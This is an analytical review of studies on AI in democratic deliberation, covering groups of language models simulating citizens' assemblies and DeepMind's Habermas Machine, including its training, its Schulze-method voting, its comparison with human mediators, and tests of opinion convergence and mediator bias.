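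The study used eleven configurations of models. Nine used five copies of one model, drawn from the GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2 families, with extended reasoning switched on or off where possible. The other two mixed models from different families. Each configuration went through every topic five times under each of three conditions, for a total of 1,980 runs. In the first condition, the models took the survey twice without discussion, which left 1,320 runs with discussion. In the second, a basic prompt told the models to deliberate as members of a citizens' assembly. In the third, a longer prompt also told them to give reasons, consider the common good and avoid "premature consensus".

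Survey results from 407 people in the same twelve assemblies serve as the human comparison. To assess how the models discussed issues, Flechtner used AQuA, a program that scores qualities such as respect and justification, and compared the models with participants in Europolis, a European deliberative poll.

| Measure | Groups of models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Manner of discussion, 0 to 4 | 2.94 | 2.98 |
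| Gain in DRI | 0.029 (longer prompt) | 0.099 |
| Diversity before discussion | 6.5 to 6.6 | 18.8 |
| Change in diversity | +0.26 to +0.37 | −1.21 |

Diversity here is the average distance between two participants' survey answers. Its units have no direct meaning, but the ratios do.

By the first measure, the models discussed the issues about as well as people did, and their scores varied much less (a standard deviation of about 0.13, compared with 0.43). The transcripts are polite and give many reasons, but Flechtner reports that the models seldom defended incompatible positions. When they seemed to diverge, they were usually developing different parts of a position they shared. A score for respect and justification can't detect this, because people who agree find it easy to be respectful.

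### How small the gain was

The models' gain in DRI was about 30 per cent of the human gain, but both estimates are imprecise. For the longer prompt, Flechtner's 95 per cent interval runs from −0.004 to 0.076, which includes zero, although a separate test found the gain statistically significant. For people, the interval runs from 0.026 to 0.196. The two intervals overlap, and with only twelve topics the true ratio could be well above or below 30 per cent. With the basic prompt, the models' gain was smaller and not statistically significant.

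Flechtner also says that the gains came mostly on practical questions and disappeared or reversed on contested ones. The largest gain, about 0.24, came on whether to replace an old bridge in Fremantle, Australia. The index fell on Swiss health care reform and on begging policy in Uppsala. If this pattern holds, it would matter for moral deliberation, because discussion among models would help least where values conflict.

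The evidence for it is thin. No single-topic effect remained significant after correction for multiple tests, and the bridge question may also involve conflicting values. In a viewpoint that Flechtner based on some of the real participants' answers, altering or replacing the bridge amounts to "cultural erasure". In a firmer test, independent judges would sort the topics into practical and contested ones before anyone looked at the results.

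The gain may also be small simply because the index has little room to rise. If five copies give nearly the same answers to everything, both correlations are already close to 1. Flechtner suggests something close to this, that models start with the shared understanding that people have to build. In that case, the small gain is partly another sign of homogeneity and not separate evidence of poor reasoning.

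Flechtner cites as further evidence an earlier study in which Umbelino and Veri compared 54 models, answering alone, with 526 people from 24 deliberative forums. The models scored 0.18 on average and the people 0.34. But the people had already finished deliberating, whereas the models saw only the survey and no transcripts. Even so, people clearly outscored only 23 of the 54 models.

### Why discussion made the models less alike

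The models started with about a third as much diversity as the humans, but part of this difference comes from the set-up. Flechtner set the temperature to zero, so each model always picked its highest-scoring next word. In nine of the eleven configurations, five copies of one model received the same survey, so their answers should have been identical apart from small technical variations in how companies run their models. The figure is therefore little guide to the range of views that one model could express at a higher temperature.

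The mixed groups better indicate how similar different models are. Their starting diversity was about 9.5, half the human level. This fits Davey and colleagues' finding that different models vary more than copies of one model but less than people.

Diversity fell by about 6 per cent among people after discussion but rose by 4 to 6 per cent among models, so discussion didn't simply make the models agree. The instruction to avoid premature consensus can't explain the rise, because diversity rose more with the basic prompt, which lacked that instruction. But copies of a model that start almost identical can hardly move closer together, and almost any disturbance will push them apart. The survey-only runs would show how much of the rise comes from taking the survey twice.

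Yao's results suggest another reason. Even without personas, copies of a model that discussed a question expressed more varied opinions than copies that answered once. Copies that answered follow-up questions on their own gained about as much variety, and on most models more. Having several turns may therefore matter more than hearing from others.

Yao's finding that discussion removes variety is compatible with Flechtner's result, because the two studies measured different things. In Yao's experiment, personas increased the average distance between opinions by about 12 per cent in discussions and 14 per cent without them, but they hardly increased the number of distinct kinds of opinion in discussions. The average distance between a group's opinions can stay the same while several minority views disappear, and Flechtner's measure would not detect that loss.

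The rise is small in any case. After the discussion, people's answers were still about two and a half times as far apart as the models'. So the models in this experiment gave similar answers from the start, whereas in some of the debates over Reddit disputes they seem to have converged because one model persuaded the others.

### Personas taken from real participants

Flechtner then gave the models different viewpoints in a pilot of 60 discussions, with three topics and two models. For each topic, he sorted the human participants into five clusters by their considerations before the assembly. A model turned the five statements that most distinguished each cluster into a description of that cluster's outlook. A second model read the description and had to identify at least three of the five statements correctly. Each discussion group had one agent per outlook.

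Starting diversity rose from about 7.5 to 27.7, well above the human average of 18.8, partly because the method exaggerates differences. It describes each cluster only by the views that set it apart, and gives every cluster one seat, whatever its size. On energy policy, the clusters contained 14, 10, 2, 2 and 1 people, so one person with unusual views had as much weight as the group of 14.

| Change during discussion | Models with personas | People |
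|---|---|---|
| Agreement on considerations | +0.066 | +0.077 |
| Agreement on policies | −0.008 | +0.104 |
| DRI | −0.058 | +0.099 |

The human figure for DRI is the average of all twelve assemblies, while the two for agreement come from the pilot's topics.

The models converged on the considerations almost as much as people did, but not on the policies. Flechtner concludes that models adjust their considerations to match their preferences, whereas people do the opposite. The figures don't support this well. Fitting reasons to policies should have made the two more consistent and raised the DRI, but the DRI fell by a small, non-significant amount. A simpler interpretation is that the models conceded points to one another but didn't change their recommendations.

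The agents may have stuck to those recommendations because their prompts told them to "adopt this viewpoint consistently" in both the survey and the discussion. Flechtner had left policy rankings out of the clustering so that the agents could work out their own preferences. But the instructions for writing the descriptions asked for the policies each outlook would support or oppose. One description says that nuclear power is the only workable way to decarbonise energy and calls for public investment in it. An agent with this prompt has little reason to rank nuclear power lower after two rounds. The persona debates over relationship disputes had a similar problem.

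The pilot is also too small to rule out a benefit as large as the one seen in people. Flechtner's p-value of 0.456 implies a margin of roughly 0.15 either side of −0.058, so the true change could be between about −0.21 and 0.10, and the upper end is close to the human gain. The personas clearly made the starting answers more varied, but whether models can reason well across those differences is still uncertain. A fairer test would give each cluster seats in proportion to its size and tell the agents that they may change their minds.

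### Two rounds against several days

Members of citizens' assemblies usually receive balanced information, hear advocates for different sides and have a facilitator, often over several days. Niemeyer and colleagues found that the biggest difference to the DRI came from group building, which means activities at the start that prepare people to deliberate together, such as agreeing on their own discussion rules. Flechtner's models got a topic, at most a short paragraph of advice, and two turns each.

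The human gain of 0.099 therefore reflects a whole programme of learning and discussion, whereas the models exchanged only ten messages. Niemeyer and colleagues acknowledge that information alone can raise the index somewhat and that its effect is hard to separate from that of discussion. Models probably know much of the background already, so they might gain less from a briefing. More rounds might not help either, since the two copies in the wartime dilemma often repeated their points over six rounds. But nobody has shown that people would do better than the models in so short a format. Testing this would require a group of people to exchange ten written messages and take the same two surveys.

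The second survey may also have made the models less likely to change their answers, because it showed each model its earlier answers and labelled them as its own. Wang and Koch found that this label can make a model favour an answer, although the effect was much weaker in recent models.

For Flechtner, a group must show good manners, a gain in DRI and diversity to count as deliberating. The groups of copies fail on diversity, but so would five like-minded people, and a group's failure on this condition doesn't show that its members can't weigh opposing views. Only the persona pilot tests this ability with enough diversity, and its prompts discouraged the models from changing their positions. Flechtner limits his conclusion to ordinary models with standard prompts and describes the pilot as diagnostic.

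His practical advice is that models can support people's deliberation, for example by summarising information or translating, but shouldn't be treated as participants whose own reasoning counts. The evidence on diversity supports at least part of this advice, despite the weaknesses of the index. Five copies of a model mostly contribute one set of views, and five different models contribute fewer than five people would. This objection applies less to the Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind also tried with an assembly of UK residents, because people supply the opinions.

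## How the Habermas Machine writes a group statement, and how people rated it

In a session with the Habermas Machine, people write their opinions, the machine drafts group statements, and people criticise and vote on the drafts. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, call the machine a "caucus mediator", after human mediators who meet each party privately before proposing something all the parties might accept. They built it at Google DeepMind and tested it on UK residents, with 5,734 participants across the whole project.

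### One question from start to finish

Groups usually had five members, who worked through three questions in about an hour. One possible question was whether the UK should lower the voting age to 16. Suppose three members want to lower it because people can work and pay tax at 16, and two want to keep it at 18 because they think younger voters would vote the way their parents do.

Each member first rates the proposal on a scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement. She then has five minutes to privately write her opinion in 10 to 200 words. The real participants wrote 65 words on average and usually gave reasons.

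The machine passes the five opinions to a language model, which writes 16 candidate statements. A second, smaller model uses each member's opinion to predict how that member would rank them. An election rule combines the five predicted rankings to pick a winning statement. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes this step as a simulated election. The machine repeats it several times to give the members several winners to choose from.

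The members now say how much they agree with each statement, judge the quality of its argument regardless of their own position, and rank the statements. The same election rule picks a winner from these real rankings, so the predicted votes determine only which statements the members vote on.

Suppose the winning statement recommends letting people vote at 16, as long as schools teach more about politics. Each member writes a private critique of it, and one opponent objects that no such lessons exist yet. The machine uses the critiques, the original opinions and the winning statement to produce revised statements by the same method. The members rate and rank these too. Finally, each member says whether they prefer the winning revision or the first winner.

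The whole cycle takes about 15 minutes, and the members know that an algorithm wrote the statements. They never read one another's opinions or reply to one another directly.

### Training the two models

Both models are fine-tuned versions of Chinchilla, a language model that DeepMind introduced in 2022. The one that writes the candidates has 70 billion parameters, and the one that predicts the rankings has 1.4 billion.

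The training data came from earlier sessions, in which 2,473 people in 578 groups discussed 1,630 questions. To get enough questions, the researchers wrote 175 examples and had Chinchilla generate 10,000 more. They kept about 5,500 of these after reviewing them for safety, clarity and potential to draw out different views.

For each group in the training data, the writing model received the members' opinions and any critiques, and learned to imitate a statement that participants had rated highly for quality. According to *Habermas Machine*, a forum post explaining the paper, the researchers fine-tuned the model in three iterations.

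The ranking model, which the researchers call a personalised reward model, gives a statement a score, r, for one person at a time, based on what that person wrote. It learned from the rankings that participants had made. A ranking of four statements contains six pairs, and in each pair the person preferred one statement to the other. The model treats the chance that she prefers statement s to statement t as

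P(s over t) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_s − r_t)).

If two statements have equal scores, a person is equally likely to prefer either one. If one leads by a point, the chance that the person prefers it is 73 per cent. Training adjusts the scores to make the preferences people actually expressed more probable. The model was also trained to predict whether a person would rate a statement's quality as high or low.

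The researchers trained both models on people's approval, and participants' own ratings of quality were the only check on whether a statement was true or its argument sound. If those 2,473 people favoured certain phrases, the machine would probably have learned to use them in statements for later groups. It would then have inherited a bias in style, even if it favoured neither side of a question.

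Of the two models, the one that predicts rankings seems to matter more. Tessler, Evans and colleagues report that when Tessler and colleagues removed parts of the system to test what each contributed, the simulated election contributed most to producing statements that groups strongly endorsed. The small ranking model also did better than Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger model that was only prompted, which the later paper attributes to the small model's training on real rankings. Gemini 1.5 Pro dates from 2024, so the comparison doesn't show that a current model would still need such training.

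The later paper also describes a weakness in the simulated election. Every member gets one equal vote, but the votes are predictions, and they may be less accurate for people who write in non-standard English or have trouble putting their views into words. Those members would have less influence over which statements were selected, though they could still rank the selected statements themselves afterwards. Tessler, Evans and colleagues suggest showing people their predicted rankings and letting them correct any mistakes.

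### Keeping similar statements from splitting the vote

One model's answers to the same request tend to be very similar, as Jiang and colleagues found with mottos and metaphors. The 16 candidate statements will therefore often include near copies, which a simple election rule handles badly.

Suppose there are four candidate statements on the voting age. A1, A2 and A3 use slightly different words to recommend lowering it to 16 and improving lessons in school. B recommends keeping it at 18. The table shows how the five members rank the statements.

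| Member | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A1 | A2 | A3 | B |
| 2 | A2 | A3 | A1 | B |
| 3 | A3 | A1 | A2 | B |
| 4 | B | A1 | A2 | A3 |
| 5 | B | A1 | A2 | A3 |

If the machine counted only first choices, B would win with two votes against one for each version of A, although three of the five members prefer any version of A to B. The majority would lose because the model had split their vote by writing three versions of the idea they favour. Each additional near copy of A that took first choices from the other versions would help B's supporters.

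The Habermas Machine uses the Schulze method, which compares the statements two at a time. Each version of A beats B by three votes to two. A1 also beats A2 by four to one and A3 by three to two, so A1 wins. Adding an A4 with almost the same wording could change which version of A wins, but it couldn't make B win, a property called independence of clones. Majorities can also form a cycle, with A1 ahead of A2, A2 ahead of A3 and A3 ahead of A1. The Schulze method then compares chains of majorities, and the strength of each chain is the size of its smallest majority.

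An election rule can only select from the 16 candidates, so it can't produce a compromise that all five members would have liked if none of the candidates expresses it. According to the 2026 paper, the researchers took no special steps to make the candidates varied or representative, beyond preventing exact duplicates.

In 2022, several of the same researchers built a forerunner that used predicted levels of agreement instead of rankings. Suppose the members' agreement with A1, on a scale from 1 to 7, is 7, 7, 7, 2 and 2, and their agreement with B is 4, 4, 4, 6 and 6. A rule that maximises average agreement picks A1, by 5.0 to 4.8. A rule that considers only the least satisfied member picks B, because its lowest score is 4 and A1's is 2. The researchers tried both kinds of rule, and others in between.

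Tessler, Evans and colleagues give two reasons for preferring rankings. Adding up scores assumes that one person's 6 means the same as another's, which is doubtful. It may also reward exaggeration. If members 4 and 5 wrote such hostile opinions that the model lowered their agreement with A1 from 2 to 1, A1's average would fall to 4.6 and B would win. With rankings, the extra hostility would make no difference, because both members already put A1 below B. But rankings don't show how strongly a person objects.

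### The comparison with human mediators

To compare the machine with people, Tessler and colleagues recruited 75 groups of six and chose one person in each at random to be the mediator. They trained these mediators to write group statements and promised them bonuses, worth up to about half their basic pay, for statements the group preferred. In each of four rounds, the group saw one statement by the mediator and one by the machine.

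The members preferred the machine's statement 56 per cent of the time and the mediator's 44 per cent. Using a statistical model, the researchers estimated the machine's share at 57.5 per cent (interval 53.5 to 61.4). Members also agreed more strongly with the machine's statements and thought them better argued. The odds of a rating above any given point on the scale were 1.36 times as high for the machine's statements as for the mediator's on agreement, and 1.54 times as high on quality. If a mediator's statement had a 50 per cent chance of such a rating, the machine's would have a 58 per cent chance on agreement and 61 per cent on quality.

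The machine's lead over the human mediators is clear but modest. The mediators were amateurs with brief training, and they still won more than two in five comparisons. Professionals might have done better. The experiment also had no critique phase, which limited both the mediators and the machine because neither could revise a statement in response to objections. Such revision is a large part of a real mediator's work. The result therefore compares first drafts, though the machine selected its draft from 16. The machine took seconds to write its draft and the mediators took several minutes. Tessler and colleagues say that this speed matters more than any "superhuman" skill at mediation.

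The comparison of the machine's statements with those of human mediators involved 439 people, including the mediators. The abstract reads as though all 5,734 participants had preferred the machine's statements, but that figure is the total for the project.

Length explains some of the machine's advantage. The machine's statements averaged 126 words and the mediators' 105, even though the researchers had tried in several pilot tests to get the mediators to write more. Length affected the rankings and both kinds of rating. After allowing for it, the researchers still found that people agreed more strongly with the machine's statements. They report this in the main text only for agreement, so length may account for part of the 56 to 44 split in preferences.

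A set of 155 people who had not been in the groups rated the statements on nine qualities. They found the machine's statements clearer, more informative, less illogical, better at capturing the majority's view and less likely to express the writer's own opinion. Their ratings showed no reliable difference in whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly, included the minority's view or were polarising.

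Some of the observed differences are uncertain because, with nine qualities tested, one difference could easily arise by chance. The p-values for illogicality, the majority's view and the writer's opinion were between 0.02 and 0.04, and none would pass a strict correction for the number of tests. The difference in clarity and informativeness, with a p-value of 0.001, would pass.

The paper's one-page summary nevertheless lists "perceived fairness" among the qualities on which outside judges rated the machine higher. The ratings support this only in that the judges saw less of the writer's own opinion in the machine's statements. When asked directly whether a statement was a fair summary, they favoured neither the machine nor the mediators. This is arguably the most important of the nine questions for a mediator, and matching amateurs on it is a modest result.

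### What the critiques added

The researchers ran the full procedure, with critiques, in three other sets of sessions, with 1,692 people in 349 groups. At the end of each round, members chose between the first winning statement and the winning revision. They chose the revision 68 per cent of the time in the first set, 64 per cent in the second and 66 per cent in the third. The preference remained after the researchers controlled for the length of the statements.

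People might prefer the revision simply because they saw it later, or because they had put effort into it. To check this, Tessler and colleagues ran a fourth set of sessions with 245 people in 50 groups. Everyone wrote critiques as before, but then compared statements from a machine that had received the critiques with statements from one that hadn't. Participants had done the same amount of work before seeing either kind of statement, and they still ranked the ones that used the critiques higher.

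After adjusting for length, the coefficient was 0.34. If it is on the same log-odds scale as the earlier ones, it would raise a 50 per cent chance to about 58 per cent. This is less than the 64 to 68 per cent in the main sessions, so effort or order may have contributed to those figures, although the two tests aren't identical.

This control is the best evidence in the paper that the machine uses what people tell it, but it doesn't show why they liked the result. The revised statement may have been a better compromise, or members may have felt heard because they recognised their own objections in it. The opponent who complained about the missing lessons might be pleased to see "some of us doubt that schools are ready", even if the recommendation hadn't changed. Showing the statements to new people with similar opinions who hadn't written critiques would help to separate the two explanations.

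The preference for revisions also appeared in the virtual citizens' assembly. The Sortition Foundation, a non-profit that helps run such assemblies, recruited 200 people who matched the UK population in age, gender, ethnicity, socioeconomic status and region. They met online for an hour a week over three weeks in spring 2023 and discussed nine questions, including immigration, Brexit and the minimum wage. They endorsed the group statements about as strongly as the earlier participants had. Unlike most real assemblies, these sessions had no expert testimony or fact-finding.

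### Habermas's objection

Tessler and colleagues named the machine after Habermas because, they wrote, he proposed that rational people who deliberate under ideal conditions will come to agree. He hadn't given permission. In April 2025 he told the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* that DeepMind's researchers had misunderstood his theory and that his name was apparently being used for promotion, according to the blog post *Habermas distances himself from Google's "Habermas Machine"* (2025). DeepMind replied that it didn't intend to use his name in future projects or services. Its researchers' January 2026 paper still calls the system the Habermas Machine. Alex Ross wrote in the *New Yorker* that Habermas, who died in 2026, had been "horrified" to hear of the scheme (quoted in Simanaitis, *Advantages of the Principled Public Sphere Part 2*, 2026).

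*Towards Automating Deliberation?* (Palomo Hernández, 2025) argues that treating agreement as the purpose of a discussion, or the measure of its success, would misread Habermas, who even called consensus "unattainable" in a 2022 article. On this reading, Habermas asked people to enter a discussion open to reaching agreement, because someone who only wants to impose a position isn't really arguing with the others. Any result also has to remain open to challenge.

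DeepMind's sentence about Habermas has some basis, since he tied the validity of moral norms to agreement. But he meant agreement reached by exchanging reasons, and the machine's participants don't exchange reasons directly. Their ratings of the statements have no bearing on whether the machine's name is a mistake.

### Whether the machine forces agreement

Palomo Hernández mainly objects that the machine makes agreement a requirement rather than a possible outcome. A discussion among people can be worth having even if they discover that they can't be reconciled. He argues that a session with the machine can't end that way, because failing to produce a joint statement counts as a failure of the session. Volpe (2025), in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, thinks AI can benefit deliberation but questions what kind of agreement a "generator of consensus" produces.

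Tessler and colleagues anticipated this objection. They say a group statement can reflect the spread of opinions in the group instead of expressing a single view. A member might endorse it because she thinks the process was fair, even if she doesn't agree with everything in it. They call this "settled disagreement".

In the later paper, Tessler, Evans and colleagues set a more modest aim. They define common ground as what people accept for the purposes of a conversation, whether or not they deeply believe it. A statement could list shared values or say that the group agrees on one point and disagrees on another, which would give the group an agenda for next time. Members might also reach "meta-consensus", accepting a result as legitimate without agreeing with its content. The statements are proposals that people can reject, and the paper says the machine shouldn't force different opinions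 into one.

These replies describe what the machine could be used for, but they are less convincing as an account of what the experiments measured. Members gave their agreement ratings in response to the question "do you personally agree with this statement?" That question doesn't cover whether the process was fair or whether a member accepts the statement as a basis for further talks. It also gave members no way to report that they had settled for a respectful disagreement, so a high rating can't show that they had.

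A high rating also doesn't show that a group agreed about the matter in dispute. Without changing their minds, all five members could strongly agree with the statement "We are divided over the voting age, but we all want young people to take an interest in politics." That statement would get the same score as one that settled the question, such as "The UK should lower the voting age," if all five had been persuaded to strongly agree with it.

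Readers could resolve this part of the dispute with data that DeepMind has already published, by sorting the winning statements into those that answer the question, those that set out a disagreement, and those that avoid the subject. If many set out a disagreement, Palomo Hernández would be wrong to say that the machine leaves no room for one. If hardly any did, the authors' reply would describe something the machine seldom does.

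In groups of five, the machine's statements do not seem to have avoided the subject. Participants rated the arguments as well as how much they agreed, and the outside judges found the machine's statements more informative than the mediators'. The training does give some reason to expect evasive statements, because a text that offends nobody is easy to endorse. Tessler, Evans and colleagues warn that the same method could produce "short, bland statements" in much larger groups.

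Optimising for endorsement and telling copies of a model to reach a joint recommendation are both procedures that researchers designed to produce agreement. But nobody told the people in the Habermas Machine's groups to approve of the statements they rated, so everyone in a group could give a poor statement low ratings.

### Whether it is deliberation at all

A second group of objections concerns the lack of conversation between participants. Palomo Hernández counts four points at which a participant does anything, two when she writes and two when she evaluates, though he leaves out the final choice between the two winners. He compares this to a factory that divides up skilled work and leaves people with the simplest tasks. The participants never have to defend a position to someone who rejects it, so in his view the process isn't deliberative, and any change in their opinions can't come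 from an exchange of arguments. BLOG@CACM's *Computation and Deliberation* accepts that the findings are statistically sound, but argues that AI should support the human and relational side of democratic participation.

The DeepMind researchers concede much of this. In their 2024 paper, they acknowledge that private mediation loses non-verbal cues and the chance to build relationships, and in their 2026 paper they add trust, empathy and reciprocity. They argue that privacy also has advantages, because people may be more honest when nobody in the group can judge them, and because a confident speaker can't dominate. In surveys after the sessions, participants usually said they had influenced the outcome, and they almost never reported unwanted pressure to adopt a view. In the later paper, the researchers call it an open empirical question whether a good proposal needs personal contact.

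Palomo Hernández overstates his case when he says that arguments play no part. Participants usually gave reasons in their opinions, a group statement can repeat those reasons, and other members can object to them in their critiques. The control that withheld critiques shows that these objections change the text enough for people to prefer the result. So some arguments pass between members, but anonymously and in the machine's words. A member can't ask what somebody meant or tell whether the machine left out the other side's best point.

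The experiments can't show whether this edited exchange is better or worse than a conversation, because none of them included one. In the closest comparison, people read and rated one another's opinions without replying, which mainly shows how their views changed. A simple experiment could test the difference by having some groups talk for 15 minutes and write a statement together while others used the machine. People would then rate the statements without knowing how each was produced. They could easily find the machine's statements clearer. The machine's advantage might be smaller if the researchers also asked group members, a month later, whether they still accepted the statement and could explain the other side's reasons.

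Palomo Hernández also argues that the machine maximises preferences, when deliberation should help people form them. Part of his evidence is out of date, because he cites the 2022 forerunner's utilitarian rule of averaging agreement, and the later machine uses rankings instead. His broader point still applies, because the ranking model predicts what a person would want from only a short opinion, written in five minutes before any discussion. But members can depart from that prediction when they vote and write critiques, and the researchers measured whether their positions had changed by the end.

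### Equal votes, real stakes and larger groups

Other objections are about values that the designers had to choose, and no preference data could show that they chose correctly. *A fair Habermas Machine should account for unequal stakes*, a letter on the paper by Spang and Coeckelbergh, raises one of these. The machine counts every member's ranking equally. That seems right when a group is discussing the voting age, but less so when five neighbours are discussing a bypass that would destroy one neighbour's house and save the others three minutes a day. Rankings prevent members from gaining influence by exaggerating how much they mind, but they also hide real differences in stakes, so the owner of the house has no more influence than someone with a mild preference for a quiet road.

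Tessler, Evans and colleagues point out that the election rule is a separate part of the system, so a designer could replace it, for example with one that gives minorities more weight. Someone would then have to decide who has more at stake, and people would have a motive to claim that they do.

Palomo Hernández makes a similar complaint about the agenda, which participants had no say in. A language model generated the questions from examples written by DeepMind's researchers, who then removed questions that might provoke offensive comments. He acknowledges that this is a limitation of the experiments, not the machine, which could work just as well on questions a group chose for itself. He also distrusts Google's motives, since a tool that appears to reduce conflict is good publicity for a company that would prefer less regulation. He offers no evidence about motives beyond the company's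 interests. DeepMind hadn't released the machine to the public, and he based his analysis on published descriptions of it.

There is least evidence about what would happen if the statements had consequences. In the experiments, no real decision depended on a statement about the voting age, so participants had little reason to be dishonest. The 2026 paper acknowledges that the machine relies on sincere opinions. If a real decision were at stake, some people might learn which opinions change the result and write those instead. Rankings make simple exaggeration less useful, but a member can still misrepresent her order of preference. The researchers say the effects are hard to predict because the system is so complex.

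Tessler, Evans and colleagues also hope to use the machine with far more than five people. A modern model could read a thousand opinions at once, but nobody could easily check whether the resulting statement reflected them or included views that no one had expressed. They therefore suggest working in stages. A thousand residents would sit at 100 virtual tables of ten, and the machine would write a statement for each table. It would then combine those statements in groups of ten, and finally combine the ten results into one statement. Anyone could inspect the statements at each stage. The proposal is still untested. If four people at every table opposed a plan and each table's statement left out their objections, the views of 400 residents would be lost before the second stage.

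## Whose opinions moved after the Habermas Machine's mediation, and in which direction

Tessler and colleagues also compared participants' own positions on each proposal before and after the Habermas Machine's mediation, because people can like a group statement without changing their minds about the question it answers. They conclude that participants often updated their views and converged on a shared perspective, but "often" is a slight overstatement because participants reported no change of view in most rounds.

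### How far the groups converged

The researchers measured group agreement by subtracting the percentage of members on the smaller side from the percentage on the larger side. A group of five that splits four to one scores 60 points (80 − 20), a three-to-two split scores 20, and a unanimous group scores 100.

Mediation raised the index by about eight points on average. In a group of five, one member moving from the minority to the majority raises it by 40 points. The average rise is therefore equivalent to one member in every fifth group, or one person in 25, moving to the majority while nobody else changes sides.

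In one set of sessions, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8 to 38.6 per cent. If all the additional unanimous groups had started out split four to one, they alone would have raised the average by about six points. Much of the convergence may therefore have come from lone dissenters who joined the other four.

The index is based on how many people are on each side, not how strongly they feel. Suppose four members rate a proposal 7 out of 7 and the fifth rates it 1. If all five later rate it 5, the index rises from 60 to 100, although the average rating has fallen from 5.8 to 5. If members softened their views but stayed on the same sides, the group could also become much less hostile without any change in the index.

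### Why they converged

In a comparison condition, 372 people rated one another's opinions but saw no group statement, and their level of agreement didn't change. This rules out the simplest explanation, that answering the same question twice brings people's opinions closer together.

It also counts against a crude form of conformity, in which dissenters give way once they know which side has more supporters and what its reasons are. People can learn both by reading the other members' opinions, so if this explanation were right, the comparison groups should have converged too.

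Mediated groups read a single text that combined the opinions, ranked several versions of it and criticised the winner. Any of these steps could have caused the difference. A dissenter may feel more pressure from a statement that the group has just chosen as its shared view than from four separate paragraphs by strangers. Researchers could test this by showing some groups the same statement without telling them it had won.

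Groups converged to a similar degree whether the winning statement came from the AI or a human mediator. People also converge when they simply talk. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026), groups held a real discussion after preparing in one of three ways. The distance between the most extreme opinions in a group shrank by 0.56 among people who had prepared with an AI that guided their reflection, and by 0.45 and 0.37 in the other two conditions.

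The direction in which opinions moved over the whole experiment didn't differ between those conditions, which the researchers take as a sign that the AI didn't steer anyone. Because one condition had no AI guidance, this tests for steering better than looking only at groups that used the AI. The Habermas Machine's comparison groups provide a similar baseline for how much opinions converged. Human-written statements led to similar convergence, but this doesn't show whether the AI influenced the direction, since two mediators can bring a group equally close together around different positions.

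### The majority and the minority

Tessler and colleagues used text embeddings to score the positions of the opinions and the statements, then estimated how much weight the statements gave to the majority and the minority. Roughly, if the majority's opinions are at 0 on a line and the minority's are at 1, a statement at 0.29 gives the minority a weight of 0.29.

The minority made up 29 per cent of a group on average. Its views had a weight of 0.29 in the initial statements and 0.36 in the revised ones. Tessler, Evans and colleagues call the initial weighting fair and say that the machine tended to over-weight minority views after the critiques. Both judgments assume that fair weighting is proportional. Strict majority rule would instead give the minority a weight near zero, and a negotiation between equal parties would give it 0.5.

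The critiques probably raised the minority's weight because people who like a statement have little to object to. In the voting-age example, the first draft already reflected the view of the three members who wanted to lower the age. The most substantial criticism came from an opponent, and the machine had to take it into account.

The weight describes a statement's wording, but not necessarily its recommendation. For example, "We favour votes at 16, although some of us fear that young people will copy their parents" is closer to the opponents' texts than "We favour votes at 16" is, even though both statements recommend the same thing.

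Participants' opinions still moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority. This is compatible with a revised statement that gives the minority more than its share of the text. The minority's weight in the statement is 0.36, which puts the statement on the majority's side of the midpoint. A minority member who moves towards it may therefore cross the midpoint and change sides, whereas a majority member could do so only if the minority's weight exceeded 0.5.

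Whether it is good mediation to move dissenters toward the majority depends on why they moved. A dissenter may have found the majority's reasons convincing once the statement expressed them well, or she may have minded losing less because the statement mentioned her objection. The agreement index would rise by the same amount in either case, so it can't show which happened.

*The Peacemaking Machine* (2025), the GovLab's account of a talk by Tessler and Bakker, reports that they acknowledged a risk that a mediator will favour majority opinions and marginalise the rest. The average weights suggest that the machine's wording didn't do this overall. But the same averages could result if the minority's view disappeared from some groups' statements and took up half of others.

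### Nine questions in the citizens' assembly

If every group moves towards its own majority, opinion in the country can stay the same, because some groups may move towards yes while others move towards no. Tessler and colleagues used the virtual assembly of 200 UK residents to test whether different groups moved in the same direction. They found some evidence that they did on five of the nine questions, but not on Brexit.

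Asked about polarised topics such as Brexit after the talk, Tessler said that the shifts in opinion were small but significant and that deeply entrenched issues were largely unaffected, according to the GovLab. This is plausible for Brexit, since most people in the UK had been hearing arguments about it for seven years by the time the assembly met.

Five positive results from nine questions is more than chance would normally produce. If no opinions had really shifted, testing each question at the usual 5 per cent level would give fewer than one positive result on average. But a shift in a common direction has several possible causes, and some involve neither a good argument nor a biased mediator.

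One possible explanation is that groups move toward their own majority's view. If 60 per cent of the population supports a proposal, supporters will form the majority in 68 per cent of randomly chosen groups of five. If every group then adopted its majority's view, support would rise from 60 to 68 per cent, even if the mediator only helped each group agree. If the population were evenly split, the same process would cause no overall shift.

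The pull of local majorities is probably too weak to explain the assembly's results on its own. If the assembly's groups converged about as much as the earlier ones did, with roughly one person in 25 changing sides, it would add only one or two percentage points to the more popular view, or two to four people in an assembly of 200. A noticeable shift would more likely need reasons that appeal to people in most groups, or a mediator that consistently favors one side.

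Groups whose majority initially opposed the view that opinions generally moved towards could help show why opinions moved. The pull of their own majority would move these groups away from that view, whereas persuasive reasons would move them towards it. A biased mediator would also move them towards it, so researchers need a separate test for bias.

### How much the bias test could have missed

Tessler and colleagues ran such a test using positions, meaning which side a person or text takes and how firmly. They could not distinguish the mediator's effect from zero (coefficient = 0.11, p = 0.152).

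The estimate and its p-value are enough to work out roughly how precise the test was. A p-value of 0.152 means that the estimate is about 1.43 times its standard error, so the standard error is about 0.077 and the 95 per cent interval runs from about −0.04 to 0.26. The data are compatible with no bias, but also with a bias more than twice as large as the estimate.

If the true coefficient were 0.11, a test this precise would find a significant effect only about 30 per cent of the time. The coefficient would have to be about 0.22 for the test to detect it 80 per cent of the time. The result is therefore good evidence against a very strong bias but little evidence for or against a moderate one.

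A more informative version of the test would first specify the smallest bias that would matter, then check whether the interval excludes it. It would also help to run the test on a deliberately slanted mediator. If the test missed that slant, its failure to find one in the real machine would be little evidence that the machine is unbiased.

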